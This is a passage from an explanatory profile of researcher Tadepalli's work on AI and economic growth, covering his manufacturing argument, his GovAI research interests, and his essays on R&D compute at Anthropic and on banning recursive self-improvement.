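His change of mind also doesn't undermine his 2024 argument about manufacturing, in which he already assumed very inventive AI. Faster AI progress makes that argument more urgent, because AI that can do most research but little physical work may arrive sooner. But faster progress could also weaken the argument if it quickly leads to capable robots.

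### His more recent work

When Tadepalli was finishing his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, he planned to blog about technology policy in developing countries, according to his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, a group that supports writing about progress. He wanted to ask how much poor countries need their own technology, and how innovation in India and China differs from that in the West. He now also writes about AI and economic growth, and his research interests at GovAI include designing economic evaluations of AI models. These evaluations could help with the disagreement about growth if they covered running and expanding factories as well as office work.

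The institute also lists two of his essays on AI development. In "R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration", he attributes much of the AI company's speed-up to the computing power it uses for research and development. If he is right, the speed-up is weaker evidence that AI is already improving itself, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments even if people design all of them.

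The other essay, "How could we ban recursive self-improvement?", suggests that Tadepalli takes the prospect of AI improving AI seriously enough to discuss banning it. He could have this concern about controlling the technology without expecting explosive growth. There is no known direct exchange about growth models between him and Davidson or Epoch's researchers in 2025 or 2026.
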